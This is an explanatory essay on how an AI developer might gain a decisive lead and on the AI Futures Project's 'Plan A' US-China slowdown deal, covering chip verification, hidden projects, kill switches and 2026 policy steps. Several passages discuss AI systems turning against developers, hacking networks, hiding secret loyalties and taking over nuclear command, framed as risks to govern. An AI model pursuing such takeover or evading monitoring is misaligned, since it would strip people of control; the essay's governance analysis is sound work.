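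Luuk doesn't model competition, but his results suggest that waiting for tests could keep two developers with excellent AI almost level, even if one AI is clearly better. A perfect agent, which always picks the best idea, finished the physical research in 38 days, only three days before the superintelligent one. Waiting for tests doesn't protect a follower whose AI is still at the ordinary level, because the leader does a year of the follower's research in six weeks.

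The simulation also makes agents run one test at a time. A leader with 50 laboratories could test 50 ideas at once, so its advantage would depend on how many laboratories it controlled. Luuk replies that running tests in parallel can't shorten any single test, and that discoveries often depend on earlier ones. That is a good reason to expect some delay, though less than in the simulation. He also assumes that tests never get faster, though he admits that a better instrument, once developed, could make every later test much quicker.

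Luuk's argument is weakest where an AI system needs no new physical discovery. It could break into computer networks at digital speed, or take over an existing dangerous machine. For these cases he recommends what he calls "physics in the loop", such as physical keys and approval by several people. In the simulation, approvals made digital work take almost five times as long for the superintelligent agent, but only 1.6 times as long for the ordinary agent.

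### A lead that grows inside the laboratory

The most serious objection to this path is that an AI developer can adopt its own AI immediately. It doesn't need customers or clinical trials, and most of its experiments run on computers. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Economic growth could stay normal for years while one company's AI went from slightly better than its rivals' to vastly better.

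If AI improves quickly inside laboratories, slow adoption outside them would hide a developer's lead without reducing it. Suppose a follower is four months behind and AI capability inside both laboratories doubles every month. The leader's AI is 16 times as capable, although neither company has changed the economy much. If the leader's AI then learns to run factories that double their output every month, the same four-month lag gives the leader 16 times the follower's output. Slow adoption would have delayed the leader's period of dominance. To prevent it, followers would have to use the extra time to close the gap, which they can do only if the leader's research slows down or its discoveries leak.

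Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid progress. They warn that outsiders who have to infer it from indirect signals will judge it far less reliably than the laboratories can. They add that a laboratory may not want to share its measurements if its competitors keep theirs private.

Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence against the objection. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in research judgement in its test. If AI can't decide which research is worth doing, people will also continue to determine how fast work in the laboratory moves.

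But the results of much AI research are easy to check. Developers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error or whether new code runs faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace applies to well-specified tasks of this kind. An AI that wrote poor papers could therefore still speed up its developer's work a great deal, at least until the developer ran short of chips for experiments.

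### Who has to wait

A physical limit protects followers when the leader can't avoid it. Learning how a material ages over five years takes five years, unless someone invents a reliable shortcut. While the leader was building a missile shield, a follower a few months behind would get the same AI and could use it to find a way around the shield instead of building its own. A general shortage of hardware can also protect followers, as it did in many of Sytsma's simulations without an intelligence explosion.

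But many limits slow followers more than the leader. Export controls keep chips from China while American companies can still buy them. A government can exempt its own military project from planning rules and safety approvals that still apply to everyone else. A company with robot laboratories can run experiments day and night while a university waits for funding. In each case the leader gets through the slow steps sooner and turns its lead in AI into a lead in other areas.

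Slow adoption can even help an attacker. In "Decentralised Mayhem", criminals succeed because shops and local governments are slow to improve their defences. A leading developer with a secret hacking model would benefit from the same delay, because it could use the model as soon as it was ready, while hospitals, power companies and armies were still installing last year's security updates.

Followers would also get less warning from a leader that was only improving its software than from one building missile sites. A follower that judged the danger by factories and economic growth might not worry until the leader was ready to build.

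## A path through agreement: the United States and China slow down together

Governments could get earlier warning by agreeing to open their AI research to one another. The most detailed proposal for this is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), which presents its recommended course, Plan A, as a year-by-year story. In the story, the United States and China slow AI research together, make it public, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Meanwhile, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

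The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, the American government makes good decisions by assumption, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Lawfare in August that he put the chance of Plan A at 18%, up from 15%. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a long interview with him, report that he sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out the plan.

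### From 2027 to the deal

In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028, AI is the dominant issue in the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five options, which the story lists from fastest to slowest.

| Plan | What the United States does |
| --- | --- |
| D | Races as fast as it can |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up part of its lead over China |
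| B | Does the same, and also slows China with export controls, sabotage or even missile strikes |
| A | Slows down together with China under a deal that each side can check |
| S | Shuts down advanced AI development together with China |

The winner chooses Plan A and proposes it to China in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains why both sides sign. Several shocks like Claude Mythos Preview have convinced Washington that it has lost control of events, but its analysts warn that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. Beijing has similar fears about AI, and because it is losing the race, a tie would be an improvement.

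The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would see itself as losing. American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity. Chinese leaders who expect those strengths to matter more than better models have little reason to accept such invasive inspections. One of the plan's authors replied that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but the deal would still fail if each government expected to win.

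### Finding the chips

Because neither side trusts the other, the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It starts with the supply of chips.

1. Inspectors go to the few factories that can make AI chips, most of them in the United States, China and Taiwan, and check that new chips go only to licensed buyers.
2. The two governments locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. Sales records help to trace the rest. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
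3. The chips go to licensed data centres, where auditors from both countries watch what they are used for.

Licensed data centres come in two types. One serves customers, whose conversations stay private, and the links between its chips are too slow for efficient training. The other does research and training, and publishes all of it.

Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, governments could probably verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort would include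 building and installing special hardware. The think tank IFP recommends that American government and industry build test sites and one fully verifiable data centre. A president who wanted to sign in 2029 would need much of this work to be well under way already.

Tracing old chips looks harder, because sales records show where chips went first, which may not be where they are now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only about $13.4 million in total. But a single company in Singapore, whose ultimate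 owners are unclear, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025.

Anyone cheating on the agreement would gain little from ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, even though it used AI chips. *Plan A* estimates that training one leading model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10% of all such devices in the world.

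### The 2030s under a shared ceiling

By 2030, the monitoring is in place. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Existing companies still train and sell AI up to that ceiling. Other countries have little say in the rules but follow them in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

The ceiling stops the leader from pulling away, and publication helps other developers reach that ceiling. They can read the leader's methods as soon as the leader uses them, without waiting for one of its employees to change jobs. Publication also makes it harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model. Kokotajlo argues that it would help courts and legislatures too. A supreme court can't judge whether a president is using AI unconstitutionally if it doesn't know what the AI is doing.

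In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning while in use. The discovery could be worth a fortune, but current safety checks are done before a model's release and would miss anything it learned afterwards. Chinese regulators are not very worried, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

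The economy meanwhile grows faster than any in history, with output rising by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Governments then cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting and trading computing power. Each American receives a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans still have paid work.

Governments confine the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor. Otherwise a country that grew faster than its rivals could build an overwhelming industrial lead, and somebody could use the new medical technology to make weapons. The cap limits growth to 100% a year, but countries that grew more slowly would still fall further behind.

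In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling on AI capability when AI is about as good as the best human experts in every field. Because they don't fully trust these systems, the governments keep them in secure data centres, where people and other AI systems watch them. They set huge numbers of the systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve it. The pause can continue until the problem is solved.

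In the story, they solve it by about 2040. AI systems then take over what *Introducing Plan A* calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes final control of nuclear weapons, while politicians still decide ordinary policy. Soon afterwards, the AI systems start an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives.

### Could a hidden project win?

A secret AI project could run on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss. *Introducing Plan A* reports that such a project would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which is one reason the two countries have to finish the work planned under the deal by about 2040.

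The scenario's estimate is that China could keep 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI chips without leaving clear evidence (80% confidence interval) if it prepared competently for a year before the deal. In the part of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million and was using about half of them for AI research, so the secret project has about 1/200 of the computing power that research was using.

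Kokotajlo guesses that having ten times fewer chips makes research about three times slower. By that rule, a project with 200 times fewer chips is about 12.5 times slower:

3^(log10(200)) ≈ 12.5

If superintelligence was a year away at full speed when the deal began, the hidden project needs about 12.5 years to reach it. This agrees with the published figure, although the full model behind that figure is more detailed. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

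| Assumption changed | Time the hidden project needs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.5 years |
| It has 1.5 million chips | 7.4 years |
| It has 30 times fewer chips than its rivals had, instead of 200 times fewer | 5.1 years |
| Ten times fewer chips make research only twice as slow | 4.9 years |
| Superintelligence was three months away when the deal began | 3.1 years |
| It can use algorithms that become 3 times as efficient each year | 3.9 years |
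| It can use algorithms that become 6 times as efficient each year | 2.9 years |

The third row matters because one author has also said that the hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. That may be the better comparison, since the laboratories weren't sharing their research then.

The assumption about algorithms matters most. The last two rows use the range of recent progress that Genewein and colleagues give. Even if algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the hidden project would need just 6.4 years. To keep it more than a decade away, the deal has to stop nearly all algorithmic progress that the project could use. It has to do so for the whole period, because a later inspection can correct a chip count but can't undo the publication of an idea.

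The starting date matters almost as much. In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, more than a year before the president in this story could propose a deal. If a deal began in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a hidden project would have much less work left to do.

The project also has to stay hidden for years. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project succeeds undetected at less than 10% and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader objected that China might still gain by signing and cheating, because slowing the United States could be an aim in itself. That is a good reason to expect some cheating, but China wouldn't gain control of the world from a project it never finished.

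### A better algorithm

Algorithms are a weak point in the plan, so the two governments would try to get most improvements in AI from larger numbers of chips, which a secret project can't copy. They would also ban some lines of research, and publicly released models would be deliberately poor at AI research. Companies would have less reason to look for a breakthrough because they would have to publish what they find. Some improvements work only with enormous numbers of chips, so a secret project with 500,000 chips couldn't use them.

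But compulsory publication would also give the hidden project every idea that does work on its chips. This is a conflict in the plan, because the same publication that keeps the legal developers level with one another makes an illegal one more dangerous.

A drastically better algorithm would help a cheat, and it could also make a deal based on inspecting large data centres useless. By some estimates, a human brain does about as much computing as one H100 chip. If somebody found a way of learning as efficient as the brain's, 500,000 of these chips might run hundreds of thousands of minds, each perhaps much faster than a person. Even a university could then own a dangerous number of chips, and inspectors who checked only large data centres would miss them.

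One author thinks such a leap is unlikely because people have long tried and failed to build brain-like AI. But those attempts were made in a world with few researchers. Under the plan, there would be vast numbers of AI systems as good as top scientists by the mid-2030s. The plan relies on monitoring to keep them from working on brain-like AI, or from discovering how to build it while working on another problem.

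Governments could restrict the supply of chips much more tightly and let algorithms improve, which would be easier to enforce. But a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which hardly matters when the rest of the world has hundreds of millions, could be formidable if everyone else had given theirs up.

### If the treaty collapses

The deal is more likely to fall apart than to be overtaken by a hidden project. One author put the chance that it would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%, or about 7% a year if the risk is spread evenly over ten years. *Introducing Plan A* compares the deal with arms control agreements. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

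If the agreement collapsed, the world could be in more danger than before. By then it might have 100 times as many chips, which Davidson calls "dry tinder". By Kokotajlo's rule, that would make research about nine times as fast, so reaching superintelligence would take about six weeks instead of the year it would have taken in 2029.

The proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both governments have a kill switch for every data centre built under the deal. A cruder option is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. If the deal broke down, the new chips would be destroyed or abandoned, leaving each country with those it had at the start. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a war than firing missiles at data centres.

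A collapse would also restore the old inequality in computing power. An Oxford proposal, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. If those shares still held when the deal began, the United States would have five times as many chips as China after a collapse and about twice its research speed. But American methods would no longer be secret, so China would start much closer behind than it was in 2029.

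*Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can clearly detect a missile launch, which helps nuclear deterrence work, whereas experts would be more likely to disagree about whether an AI breakout was happening. A government might also press the switch for an unrelated reason. For example, China could gain from destroying everyone's AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. As the argument over continual learning shows, the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of pressing the switch. One of the plan's authors replied that transparency and the switches would still be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for something more formal. That may be true once the deal exists, but governments are unlikely to give each other the power to damage their economies without knowing how they would resolve a disagreement.

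### Would the leader give up its lead?

Plan A asks the United States to let its closest rival draw level. A simple calculation shows when that would be in its interest. Let control of the world be worth 1 to a government and losing be worth 0. Define

- p as its chance of winning the race if nobody signs
- c as the chance that the winner keeps control of its own AI
- h as the chance that the deal holds
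- S as the value to the government of a deal that holds
- q as its chance of winning a new race if the deal collapses

The government should sign if

h × S + (1 − h) × q × c > p × c

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning if it races now and a 60% chance if it signs a deal that later collapses, and the deal has an even chance of holding. If the winner has a 50% chance of keeping control of its AI, the leader should sign if it values a lasting deal more than half as much as ruling the world. If the winner has a 90% chance, the leader has to value the deal more than nine-tenths as much. The follower has a 20% chance of winning now and a 40% chance after a collapse, so it should sign if it values a lasting deal at all.

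On these numbers, China's decision is easy, while America's depends mainly on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of its own AI. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn against their developers under present conditions, so he can recommend the deal to Americans on purely selfish grounds. A president who trusted the companies' engineers to keep control would refuse it. A smaller American lead would also make the deal more attractive. If America had a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of controlling its AI, it should accept a deal worth only 30% as much as ruling the world.

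Real governments don't measure everything they value on a single scale, and few American voters want to rule the world. But the calculation explains why some critics think no deal is possible. They think China might accept nothing less than equality while Washington insists on staying ahead.

Kokotajlo cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case where the leading power restrained itself to get an agreement. He thinks the daily work of an agreement between the United States and China would look more like the American-Soviet alliance in World War II, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. The United States and the Soviet Union had been close to enemies before the war, and the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project during it. But they shared an enemy that was already attacking, and many officials don't yet see AI as that kind of threat.

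He now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before China signs. He would prefer that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American ones, so slowing the Americans would slow the Chinese too.

### Two governments over everyone else

Plan A prevents either country from dominating the other, but the two together would control nearly all the world's advanced chips. If they can decide what AI anyone may build, they may hold a decisive strategic advantage as a coalition. In the scenario, a practice is banned everywhere when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. This rule gives India or Brazil very little protection if Washington and Beijing agree on something that harms other countries.

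The two governments could also use the monitoring equipment to watch their own citizens. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that customers' conversations would be no more exposed than they are today. *Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that the equipment would give governments physical access to those conversations, and that strong guarantees of deletion would cover very little AI. The plan allows the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to run with a strong guarantee, 100 million with a weaker one, and 100 billion with none. It also bans new advanced open-weight models, which would otherwise give people a private alternative.

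One author answered that the plan would still work with far more private computing and without that ban. He thinks a race would lead to worse surveillance, because fewer companies in fewer countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. A reader of the exchange was unconvinced, because any plan that spreads power has a similar version in which the people carrying it out keep more of it, and those people will choose which version to follow. Transparency makes a switch to that version easier to notice, but somebody outside the two governments still needs the power to object.

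After 2040, that somebody might have to include the AI systems. They hold the final say over nuclear weapons, so people's safety depends on alignment having worked. The plan delays any dominance by AI until people have had a decade to prepare, but it doesn't permanently keep AI too weak to dominate.

### A project for the other countries

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that "AI bridge powers", its term for countries other than the United States and China, could gain some influence by building leading models together, though a mid-sized economy probably couldn't build one alone. Owning advanced AI themselves would protect their sovereignty and security.

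By the blueprint's figures, everyone outside the United States and China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, half of it in the European Union. Even if they pooled it, the United States would have 7.5 times as much, which would put them about ten and a half months behind at recent rates of progress.

Under open competition, a project that far behind could become irrelevant once AI research sped up. Under Plan A, the joint project could catch up, because the American developers would have to stop at the ceiling and publish their methods. The project would in turn support the treaty by giving other countries their own AI and expertise to check what Washington and Beijing were doing. But inspectors would have another data centre complex to watch, and there would be more governments that might leave the deal.

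### Real steps in 2026

A deal had become less far-fetched by September. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. Earlier in the summer, about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. Kokotajlo was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it.

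On 29 September, American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Outside auditors could become a first step towards the kind of inspection Plan A needs. But none of these six companies is Chinese, and hiring an auditor doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

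One company slowed down by itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

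Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This may protect the public from criminals, but it could widen the gap between the models the company's staff can use and those available to everyone else. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, but this reduces its advantage only slightly.

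The AI Futures Project's near-term suggestions include narrowing that gap and requiring companies to use at least 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research. If every leading laboratory now used 60% for research, the rule would cut that to a third, and Kokotajlo estimates that research would become about 1.7 times slower. A year's progress would then take about 20 months, a delay of eight months instead of two or three days.
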